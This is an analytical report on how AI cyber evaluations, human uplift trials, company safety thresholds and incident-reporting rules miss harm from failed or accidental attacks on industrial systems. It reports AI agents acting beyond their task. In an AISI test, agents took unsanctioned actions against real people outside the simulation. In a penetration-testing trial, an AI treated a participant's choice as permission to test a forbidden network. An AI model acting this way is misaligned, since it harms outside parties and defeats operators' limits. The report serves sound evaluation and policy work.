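The Last Ones already scores partial progress in detail. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the test's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, and that an agent's score rises with each milestone it reaches on the way to stealing data from a protected database. An agent that crashed three computers before reaching the sixth milestone would get the same score as one that crashed none, even if the attack were divided into 90 milestones.

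Progress affects how much harm an agent has the opportunity to do, so evaluators could use the records of an existing test to calculate an upper limit on the number of failures in which the agent itself disturbed equipment, without a better simulation of the plant. If three of ten attempts on an industrial range succeed, two fail after reaching the control network and five never reach it, the limit is two. Both of those failures may have been harmless, and the limit excludes precautionary shutdowns by operators who find an intruder in the office network.

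AgentCyberRange also has some features that a test of unintended harm would need. In some of its networks, a simulated defender watches for suspicious activity and reacts. Liu and colleagues found that agents repeatedly set off decoys and left warnings in the logs, which could expose them in a real attack. They report this as an observation, but it doesn't affect the score, which depends only on the computers the agent controlled.

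Other features of the software could hide harm if a designer copied them for an industrial range. The software resets the network after every run so that each agent starts from the same position. If an agent had frozen a controller, the reset would erase the evidence unless something had recorded it first. The software also separates the agent's failures from those of the test equipment, but a frozen controller could easily look like faulty equipment. The Polish heat plant made a similar mistake when it blamed its contractor for the attack on its turbine.

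Decisions about which runs to count matter for the same reason. Liu and colleagues calculated each model's success rate from completed runs only, leaving out those interrupted by technical problems or refusals. The excluded runs included 12 in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons. Leaving out refusals gives a fairer measure of skill, but an estimate of expected harm should include them as harmless failures. An industrial test that left out every interrupted run might also discard runs in which the agent had broken the plant.

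Tests can also miss harm that an agent causes before it recovers from a mistake. The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63 percent of the easy challenges in one of its test suites and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* lists recovery from intermediate failures among the abilities its tests cover. Recovery is useful on an office network, where an attacker can often try again. At a water plant, the first attempt might stop the pump and the second might achieve the attacker's goal, but a test would record the success and not the outage.

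### Checking the final state of a device

Testers can check the equipment instead of relying on the agent's own account. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) does this with an emulated electricity substation, in which software stands in for the real devices. In 60 of the 81 tasks, the agent reads configuration files or recorded network traffic, so it cannot disturb anything. In the other 21, it interacts with a running emulated device. Where a task calls for a change to the device, the test software checks whether that change happened. Some tasks combine this check with a written answer and can give partial credit.

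GPT-5.1, the best of the five models, got 86.4 percent of the tasks right overall. On the live tasks, it scored about 60 percent with general-purpose software and 98 percent with software designed for substations. The smallest model, GPT-5 nano, improved from 40 to 57 percent with the same change. These models are now well behind the best available, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. But they suggest that a model's failure rate on industrial equipment depends heavily on the software the model is given, which an evaluator would have to choose realistically.

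Keppler and colleagues check the device itself, which comes closer to measuring harm than counting captured computers would. But the checks they describe are for the change that the task requested. An agent might switch off the wrong circuit, switch it back on and then complete the task correctly. The final state would be as intended, although at a real substation some customers would have lost power in the meantime. To detect this, the evaluator would need a record of the device's state throughout the attempt and a list of what should not have changed.

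The models also made many mistakes that evaluators could classify if they had better records. They often tried to change read-only values, and some got stuck in loops when they received an unfamiliar response. The emulated device apparently tolerated this, as some real devices would, but the accidents with network scans show that others might not. Keppler and colleagues acknowledge that emulation cannot replace research on manufacturers' own equipment. They plan to move some tasks to real hardware and to add a standard evaluation of "safety-critical failure modes", which might capture some of the harm that the current scores omit.

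### A model water plant and a real controller

The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) runs a detailed model of a water treatment plant for CISA. In summer 2025, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 recreate attacks on the model plant so that defenders could look for weaknesses, make changes and repeat the attacks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives PNNL's estimate that recreating the attacks took three hours instead of several weeks.

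Success in this test meant reproducing a chosen attack, and the main reported result was the time saved. When one of the researchers' tools failed during a run, Claude found another way to continue, which Anthropic presents as resourcefulness. In its article, Anthropic does not mention any unintended effects on the simulated plant or say whether anyone looked for them. PNNL was well placed to look, because a model of the physical process can reveal an unplanned stoppage that a simulated office network cannot.

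The security company Forescout used a real controller instead. Its researchers had already developed an attack on one model of controller, and their first goal was to see whether Claude could help them adapt it to a similar one. According to Forescout, Claude did so with extensive human help. The final stage cost $535.74 in AI use and took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. These figures exclude the earlier stages, and the cost excludes the researchers' pay.

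The researchers steered Claude away from dead ends and false leads, and supplied technical information it had not worked out. They also switched to a more capable version of Claude after early attempts failed. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's vice-president of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how".

The researchers then asked Claude to give them lasting control of the device. During the failed attempt, one of the programs Claude wrote permanently disabled the controller. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) records the destruction as accidental.

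The amount of harm the experiment appears to have done depends on when the evaluator stops measuring. A test that ended at the first goal would have recorded one success and an intact controller, even though the controller crashed repeatedly before Claude reached that goal. The first crash was useful evidence in the laboratory that the attack might work, but the same crash at a plant could have stopped a pump. A score that gave partial credit for the crash would therefore have counted a potential outage as progress.

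Forescout accepts that, at present, the same researcher could have reached the first goal faster and more cheaply without AI, and kept the controller working. If so, the AI's uplift for that expert was negative on time and cost, and using it led to an accident. Forescout did not repeat the experiment without AI, so this is the researchers' judgement. A beginner, by contrast, would probably have achieved nothing without AI, and so would not have destroyed anything.

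Forescout nonetheless expects the work to require less expertise and money as models improve. It thinks the cost and difficulty currently make this kind of attack less attractive than easier ones. It concludes that the more immediate risk is "an authorized agent taking the wrong action on a physical system", not an agent that decides by itself to attack a controller. The company sells security for such systems and benefits when their owners worry. But it also published details that make its experiment look less threatening, including the cost and the amount of human help.

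One destroyed controller is not enough to estimate a failure rate. The loss of the only device tested is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 2.5 to 100 percent. Claude tried more than one program on the device, but Forescout does not say how many, so the loss rate per program cannot be calculated either. Experiments that destroy equipment are also more likely to make the news. To estimate a loss rate of 10 percent with reasonable precision, evaluators might need 100 attempts, which would destroy about ten controllers and still leave a range of roughly 5 to 18 percent.

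The experiment shows how a simulation can miss permanent damage, because researchers can restore simulated equipment from a copy. But Forescout's controller was in a test environment and wasn't running a plant, so the loss had no effect on a physical process. The model plant at PNNL could show what happens to the water when something goes wrong. A test that connected real controllers to a simulated process, as Staves and colleagues did with their water tank, could record both the damage to the device and the effect on the plant.

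### Recording what agents do outside the task

Evaluators can count side effects by reviewing test records, as AISI did after an incident in July 2026. Some agents in a routine cyber test used their internet access to act against real people and organisations outside the simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8 percent).

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3 percent). The remaining 44 runs, with five other models, contained none. The percentages are rough because the runs were not independent. Some agents used things that an earlier agent had left online, and AISI traced most of the actions to a single sustained line of activity.

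AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Some of the actions had limited effects in contained circumstances, and the most serious attempts failed, in several cases only because people were vigilant. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert. It then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

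A success rate for the 122 runs would not have shown any of this. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving the system. Staff then searched all the runs with automated tools, and experts read the records. Earlier tests may also have had side effects that their scores did not show, and AISI is checking them for similar unnoticed behaviour.

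Side effects on an industrial range would be harder to count from the agents' records alone. AISI could identify the 19 actions largely from such records, because targeting a stranger is out of bounds whatever the result. But the same instruction to a pump may do nothing or cut off the water, depending on the state of the plant. Evaluators would have to match the agent's actions with readings from the process, and continue the readings after the agent stops, since a tank can take hours to run dry.

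AISI now monitors its tests as they run, so that it can block an agent that goes beyond its task. On an industrial range, a similar system could record when a process stopped or a safety system activated, before the software reset the range for the next run. But blocking a dangerous action would also prevent the harm that evaluators want to count, so they would have to let the agent damage the simulated plant while blocking its access to anything outside the range.

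A US Department of Energy testing tool for utilities and other infrastructure operators could help measure harm from failed attacks. One of its methods makes a scenario harder until the AI model fails, to find the limits of the model's ability. Near those limits, an agent may be able to reach the control equipment but not control it. An operator who also recorded the simulated process could see which of those failures stopped the plant.

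## How human uplift studies define success

A human uplift study compares what people can do with an AI system and what similar people can do without it. In the most rigorous kind, a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, so any consistent difference should come from the AI. The comparison group usually keeps ordinary tools such as a search engine. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose a primary outcome, or endpoint, by which they will judge the result, and they may also name secondary outcomes. Choosing in advance stops them from searching the data afterwards for the most impressive difference.

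Researchers who measure only whether people complete a task can miss a large effect of AI. In an invented example, 100 people with AI and 100 without it try to take control of a pump at a simulated water plant.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Took control of the pump | 10 | 10 |
| Failed and stopped the plant by mistake | 5 | 20 |
| Failed harmlessly | 85 | 70 |

Measured by completion, AI made no difference, but four times as many people shut the plant down by accident with AI as without it. If a clean success does 10 units of harm and a harmful failure does 2, as in the earlier example, total harm is 110 units without AI and 140 with it.

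For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had worked on human uplift studies in fields from biology to software engineering. The threats to validity they list include outcome measures that capture only some of the pathways relevant to a decision. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a sound measurement of a poorly chosen outcome "a credible answer to the wrong question".

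### Trials of AI help with cyberattacks

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the research institute RAND ran a trial with 157 people for AISI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that half the participants could use leading AI models and the other half had no AI. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds. The main results show how many people completed each of three simulated attacks from start to finish.

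On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals. Models refused at least one request from half of the participants who had AI, so the trial measured the effect of AI with its safeguards on.

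AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it mainly gave novices basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than improving their work at every stage. On an industrial network, a beginner who gets further before failing has more chances to break something.

The completion rates were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to AI agents available in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and needed human help only when a process hung. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests.

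One trial did count a kind of side effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers and paired them by experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI coding agent, and the other could not use any AI. Each tester spent eight hours attacking an identical copy of a simulated company network, with instructions on which parts to leave alone. The testers had no single goal. Experts checked the weaknesses they reported and gave points for severity.

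Testers with AI averaged 15.3 verified findings, compared with 5.6 for those without. The AI user had more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Thirteen testers with AI found weaknesses in the internal part of the network, compared with three without. But a tester without AI had the highest individual score.

Yu and colleagues also counted overreach, meaning actions against computers or networks outside the agreed limits. Fifteen of the 20 AI users overreached at least once, compared with two of the 20 participants without AI. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise in about one trial in 1,000. AI users made 505 of these attempts and the others made 8. But four people accounted for 87 percent of the 505, so the number of people who overreached is a more reliable measure than the number of attempts.

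Some of the gap may come from how the researchers counted. They had screen recordings of everyone but also had logs of the AI's actions for the AI users, so they may have missed more overreach in the other group. AI users also got further into the network, where they may have had more opportunities to overreach. Neither explanation seems to fully explain a gap between 15 people and two. When the researchers ran the same AI by itself, it never broke into the internal network but still overreached 73 times.

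Going beyond set limits can disrupt infrastructure, even though it isn't damage in itself. The consultants hired by a gas utility stopped its pipelines this way. The simulated network in this trial contained no industrial equipment, but having a person in charge did not reliably prevent overreach. In one case, the AI suggested testing a forbidden network, treated the participant's choice of that option as permission, and continued even after noting that the network was outside the original limits.

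Other evidence on AI's effect on hackers is weaker. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that AI helped experienced teams in a hacking contest, while less-skilled teams did worse with it. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the 120 that used it may have differed in other ways from the 958 that did not.

No published uplift trial appears to have covered industrial control systems, and no published cyber trial appears to have recorded crashes or damage. Unpublished trials may have done either. Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers about 16 studies, three of which the researchers did not expect to publish because of commercial or security concerns.

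### Biology trials and the meaning of critical failure

Researchers have developed uplift trials further in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks. One group had only the internet, while the other also had leading AI models without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. Most of the experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, wanted participants in safety tests to have such training or experience.

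The primary outcome was completion of all three core tasks, and staff scored the samples without knowing which group had produced them. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

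The secondary outcomes were more informative. Hong and colleagues had planned to score each task separately and record an intermediate milestone in each. They also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, they pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 included no effect.

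These outcomes measure progress, much as partial credit does in tests of AI agents. Hong and colleagues also counted attempts and checked whether participants had asked for the right materials, but they describe no primary, secondary or exploratory outcome that covers accidents or broken equipment. A participant who ruined a week's work would count as not having finished, the same as one who never started.

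The choice of task and outcome can also change how large the uplift appears. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 4.16 (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This study and Active Site's laboratory study both used models from around mid-2025, so the difference between computer and laboratory work probably explains much of the gap in their results.

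In May 2025, Anthropic published a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Nobody carried out a plan. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against detailed criteria.

The comparison group scored 25 percent on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet and 2.53 times for Opus. It had decided that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

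That caution was reasonable because the ratio depends heavily on the comparison group's score, which Anthropic gives as 25 percent plus or minus 13 points. The ratio for Opus would be above 5 if the true average was 12 percent and below 2 if it was 38 percent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a human uplift trial for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic.

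All the participants also made what Anthropic calls "critical failures", meaning errors that would stop a plan from working. Deloitte's graders judged how close each plan came to a working solution, so a plan that would have injured the person attempting it and a plan that would have done nothing could both contain a critical failure. As with the failed plans from the Frenos tests, graders could separate the two by also judging what would probably happen if someone tried each plan.

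### Why researchers choose narrow endpoints

A narrow endpoint makes it easier to plan a trial that can detect an effect. Hong and colleagues expected about 19 percent of people without AI and 40 percent of people with it to complete the core tasks. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people per group would have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. But so few people completed the tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Researchers in this position have little reason to divide their attention among more outcomes.

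Testing more outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. If researchers test ten independent outcomes that AI does not affect, each at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will appear significant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5 percent for new claims about AI's effects.

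Completion is also often easier to judge than severity. Yu and colleagues had two experts rate the severity of 128 findings on a five-level scale with written definitions, and the experts still disagreed on 13. Anthropic considered another of its biology tests unreliable because people graded it by hand.

The other main reason is that researchers want an endpoint connected to severe harm. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls completion of the core tasks "our most demanding measure", and these tasks represent skills that could help someone make a dangerous virus. Broken laboratory equipment has no such connection. But this is a weaker reason to ignore failed attacks on a water plant, because a failed attack can itself cut off the water supply.

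### Whether harmful failures could be a secondary outcome

None of these reasons prevents researchers from recording harmful failures alongside completion. Drug trials routinely record side effects as well as whether the drug worked. The extra measurement does not make the primary test less sensitive if researchers define the secondary outcome in advance and still judge the trial by the primary one.

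Small studies can also separate kinds of mistake that a single accuracy score would combine. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 people on detecting scam emails or network intrusions. With AI help, participants raised fewer false alarms in the email task and missed fewer attacks in the intrusion task.

Harmful failures might be easier to study than completions if they are more common. The RAND and Active Site trials each had just under 80 people per group, enough for about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in harmful failures from 5 to 20 percent. Rare disasters would be impractical to measure this way, because detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent would take about 2,300 people per group.

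A record of accidents would be particularly useful when completion rates are very low or very high. Almost nobody completed RAND's harder attacks in 2025, and the agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested in 2026 solved all the challenges. In both cases, two AI systems would have similar completion rates even if one caused far more outages than the other.

To avoid disputes between graders, the researchers could define a harmful failure by readings from the simulated plant, such as a pump stopping for more than ten minutes. They would also have to test whether AI increases or decreases harmful failures, because it could reduce accidents as well as cause them. Hong and colleagues tested only whether AI increased success.

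The main comparison should include everyone in both groups, not only the people who reached the control equipment. AI may help less capable participants get that far, so comparing only those who did could make AI users appear more accident-prone simply because more of them were beginners.

Accidents, a secondary outcome, could lower the completion rate, which is the primary one. If a mistake stopped the simulated plant for the rest of the trial, the participant could no longer complete the attack. Penalising accidents could also lower the rate by making participants more cautious than a real attacker. Researchers could avoid both problems by recording each stoppage, restarting the plant and letting the participant continue without a penalty. Active Site already allowed unlimited attempts at its tasks.

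The simulated plant would probably be the largest added expense. AISI could use Cooling Tower for a trial with human participants if the simulation shows when the process stops.

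## Which harms safety thresholds and reporting rules count

AI companies test their models partly to decide whether to release them and with what safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs those decisions at the company, calls for tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". If a policy or law leaves out a kind of harm, a company has little reason to build a test that measures it, such as a simulated water plant.

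Some of these rules cover risks a developer can foresee, and others cover events that have already happened. A hypothetical case helps to compare them. Attackers use an AI model to try to contaminate a town's water, but make a mistake that shuts the water plant for a day. Nobody is hurt, and the outage costs $4 million.

### Company thresholds

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The equivalent policies at OpenAI's two main American rivals are Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

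| Company | What the cyber threshold turns on | Harm the policy is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google | Uplift, measured as added expected harm | "Severe" harm, with no figure |
| Anthropic | Capability, in a separate compliance document | Harms such as existential threats |

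OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, designates Astra as the company's first Critical model. The designation is based on Astra's capabilities and did not require evidence that it had caused an outage.

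The invented water plant attack would not count towards either threshold, because both describe skill and the outage came from a mistake. The target might not count as hardened either, since the attackers who hit American water systems in July 2026 got in through controllers that still had default passwords. But one risk that OpenAI associates with the High threshold is more attacks of existing kinds, which would probably mean more botched ones. The safeguards OpenAI adds at that threshold could therefore prevent harmful failures that its tests did not count.

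Google's threshold comes closest to the expected-harm calculation. A model reaches it by helping attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Any complete estimate of expected harm includes harm from failed attempts, so the wording doesn't exclude it. However, one day without water in one town would presumably fall far short of severe.

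In April 2026, Google added a lower set of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk that a model undermines human control, but not cyberattacks. Google says it may add others. A cyber threshold at this level would be the natural place to count AI-assisted outages at utilities.

Google treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk, reasoning that it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to the relevant harms. This is reasonable for attacks that require skill, but less reassuring for a mediocre model that helps beginners reach a controller and then gives them bad advice.

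The thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses legal definitions in a separate framework. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduces that framework, which covers cyberattacks and sorts models into tiers by capability.

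### Foreseen risks in law

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and European law, uses similar figures. Its financial threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in the *Preparedness Framework*, so OpenAI applies two definitions of severe harm to the same models. OpenAI says it still uses the *Preparedness Framework* to manage the most serious risks, while the newer framework addresses specific legal obligations.

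SB 53 measures harm to people and property, not whether the attackers got what they wanted. A failed attack could therefore count if it did enough harm. The apparent ransomware attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated $2.5 billion, and may have failed from the attackers' point of view. Nobody has shown that AI played a part, but the case suggests that a failed attack can cause more than $1 billion in losses. Most of those losses were lost business, however, and a court might not count unbuilt cars as damaged or lost property. The same doubt would apply to a water outage that damaged nothing.

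Another condition in SB 53 excludes many AI-assisted attacks, however much damage they cause. The law covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. In Monterrey, a person probably stayed in charge while Claude did most of the technical work. If that attack had cut off the city's water and caused a billion dollars of damage, it might still have fallen outside this part of the definition. The law does cover expert-level help to people creating or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

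The European Union's AI Act sets no figure for the equivalent term, systemic risk. It refers to the wide reach of the most capable general-purpose models and to serious negative effects that can spread at scale. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, names cyberattacks as one of the risks they must assess. OpenAI's framework closely follows the Code in describing this risk as large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems. An unsophisticated attack that stopped a pump by mistake would not obviously fit this description, but OpenAI's description of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes "attacks or accidents".

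### Incidents that have already happened

Under SB 53, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply again. They also include loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. A developer whose AI agent escaped its operator's control and shut down a water plant would have to report the incident under this second category if a worker was hurt, but not if the town only lost its water.

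The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is broader. It covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly, so a protective shutdown could qualify.

The word "irreversible" would exclude most of the known outages, even if someone showed that AI had caused them. Workers in Braham restored the water within a couple of hours, and the British power plant was reportedly offline for four days. The word is less clear when a plant can reopen only after its owner replaces destroyed equipment.

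An attack that falls outside the infrastructure category could still count as serious harm to property or the environment, which does not have to be irreversible. A ruined turbine or a large chemical leak might qualify even if the plant reopened the next day. The hypothetical outage in this section would probably not qualify in any category, since the town got its water back and nothing broke.

The Code gives developers two days to make a first report of a serious infrastructure disruption and 15 days for harm to property or the environment. Both periods start when developers learn that their model was involved. OpenAI expects to detect incidents through automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press. These might not reveal a botched attack on a small water plant. The plant's operators might blame a faulty pump, as those at the Saudi petrochemical plant blamed their equipment,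 and the developer might see only a user asking for help with a script.

### Whether small outages add up

Suppose AI led to 300 extra outages a year like the one in the invented case. At $4 million each, they would cost $1.2 billion. Under SB 53, each would be a separate incident with 0.4 percent of the damage needed to count, and their costs would not be added together. A single outage costing $1.1 billion would meet the financial threshold, although it would do less damage than the 300 smaller ones combined.

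A coordinated campaign is harder to classify. If a single AI-written script stopped 300 plants over a weekend, a regulator could argue that this was one incident. The July 2026 attacks, in which CISA saw malicious activity against more than 100 water systems, would raise the same question if investigators found that AI had carried them out. It would be much harder to argue that there was only one incident if unrelated attackers stopped 300 plants over a year.

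Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" can be read in two ways. It could mean that the added harm is severe in total, in which case 300 outages might count. Or it could mean more expected harm from events that are each severe, in which case the outages would not count. The second reading fits better with how Google sets its thresholds, which is by tracing the main ways a model could lead to severe harm.

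OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not require the harm to come from a single incident, but adding up the harm from smaller incidents would make little practical difference. It would take 50,000 outages at $4 million each to reach $200 billion. The AI Act's concept of systemic risk gives more reason to count incidents together, because it concerns effects that spread at scale. A model that caused hundreds of small outages might pose a systemic risk even if none of them was a serious incident.

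Treating each incident separately is hard to justify by expected harm alone. A 10 percent yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster has the same expected cost as 25 certain outages each year at $4 million each, which is $100 million a year. The disaster is still more worrying in other ways, because a society can usually absorb 25 scattered outages. Adding up small harms without limit would also make any widely used technology look catastrophic. Regulators would have to count only the outages that would not have happened without AI, and the causes of small outages are often the hardest to establish because few people investigate them.

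### A destroyed controller in the OECD's records

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on Forescout's experiment shows that an incident record can include unintended harm. The entry mentions the accidental destruction of the controller as well as the adapted attack, and lists the type of harm as economic or property and the affected party as business.

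Yet the monitor labels the event a hazard, meaning that harm might plausibly follow, rather than an incident. The stated reason is that "no actual harm" from this use of AI had been reported. That contradicts the entry's summary, unless "harm" means harm to someone outside the experiment. That reading has some merit, because the researchers had put their own equipment at risk and no plant depended on it.

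An AI system generated the entry's text, and the OECD warns that the monitor's content does not represent its official views. So the contradiction may be an error rather than a policy, but it would still affect anyone who used the monitor for statistics. A count of incidents would leave out the controller, but a search for property harm would find it, because the entry's summary and harm field include information that its label omits.

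### Incident reports and near misses at industrial sites

Incident reports from industrial sites are inconsistent and incomplete. Vidal, Moradpoor and Maglaras (2025), in *Everyone Needs AIR*, reviewed the main security standards for operational technology and found that they call for incident reports but mostly do not specify what to record, so companies settle the contents in their contracts with suppliers. Standards for office computing are more detailed, but omit physical effects such as abnormal pressure or voltage.

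Vidal and colleagues propose a standard report with 25 fields. Separate fields cover the effects on safety, operations, the environment and finances, and the estimated time to a safe recovery. Others record the actions staff took in response, including changes to the process and the network and steps concerning people's safety. These fields would have helped to distinguish the effects of the July water attacks from those of the utilities' precautions.

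The proposal has no field for the attacker's apparent aim or for the use of AI. An analyst could use the reports to add up the harm from attacks, but not to separate the harm of successful attacks from that of failed ones or to estimate AI's share. Vidal and colleagues tested the format by comparing it with existing standards and applying it to the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, so nobody yet knows how well it would work during an emergency.

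A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not. Examples include the robot arm that swung round with a person in the room and the attack Kaspersky described in which employees noticed altered settings before any products spoiled. Near misses are useful because they are usually more common than accidents and can reveal the same weaknesses.

The North American electricity industry collects reports of some failed attacks. Under the reporting standard that Vidal and colleagues reviewed, grid companies must report a successful compromise within an hour and describe its functional impact, how the attackers got in and how far they went. They have until the end of the following day to report attempts to compromise certain systems. This produces a record of harmless failures that most other industries lack, although it would not include an accident that nobody recognised as an attack.

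AI developers have weaker obligations. The EU Code mentions near misses as part of the background to a serious incident, so a developer might describe them after such an incident has happened. AISI went further by publishing the 19 unsanctioned actions its agents had taken, though it found no real-world harm. No public scheme appears to collect near misses from AI-assisted attacks on industrial sites.

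A scheme for reporting failed attacks would need a minimum threshold, because automated probes reach industrial devices all the time and reporting every one would make the useful cases hard to find. The scheme could cover only cases where intruders reached a control network, or where staff caught a change to a process before it caused harm.

### The case for high thresholds

Crossing a threshold can delay development and require more computing power. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in August. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much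 computing power as the activity it monitored.

Imposing burdens like these because a model had stopped one simulated pump would be disproportionate. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise says it sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. This argument for a high threshold is better than the general worry that small outages will distract evaluators, because it explains what burdens a lower threshold would impose.

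But that argument is about how to respond, and a company can record a harm without responding as it would to a catastrophe. Google's lower thresholds already call for proportionate measures, and Google can consider the frequency and severity of related events in its assessments. OpenAI's incident response plan goes beyond its legal duties, and the company can use investigations of past incidents when it assesses a model. Vidal and colleagues propose sending engineers, managers and regulators only the parts of an incident report that each group needs.

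Events well below a threshold already affect decisions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its research and tightened its security, partly because of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and partly because of early evidence about Astra's capabilities. The incident fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm.

Counting stopped pumps also means paying for a simulated plant, and a company with no duty to count them may prefer to spend that money testing the capabilities its thresholds cover. It may also avoid the test because a published record of how often a model shut down a simulated water plant could become evidence in a lawsuit after a real shutdown.
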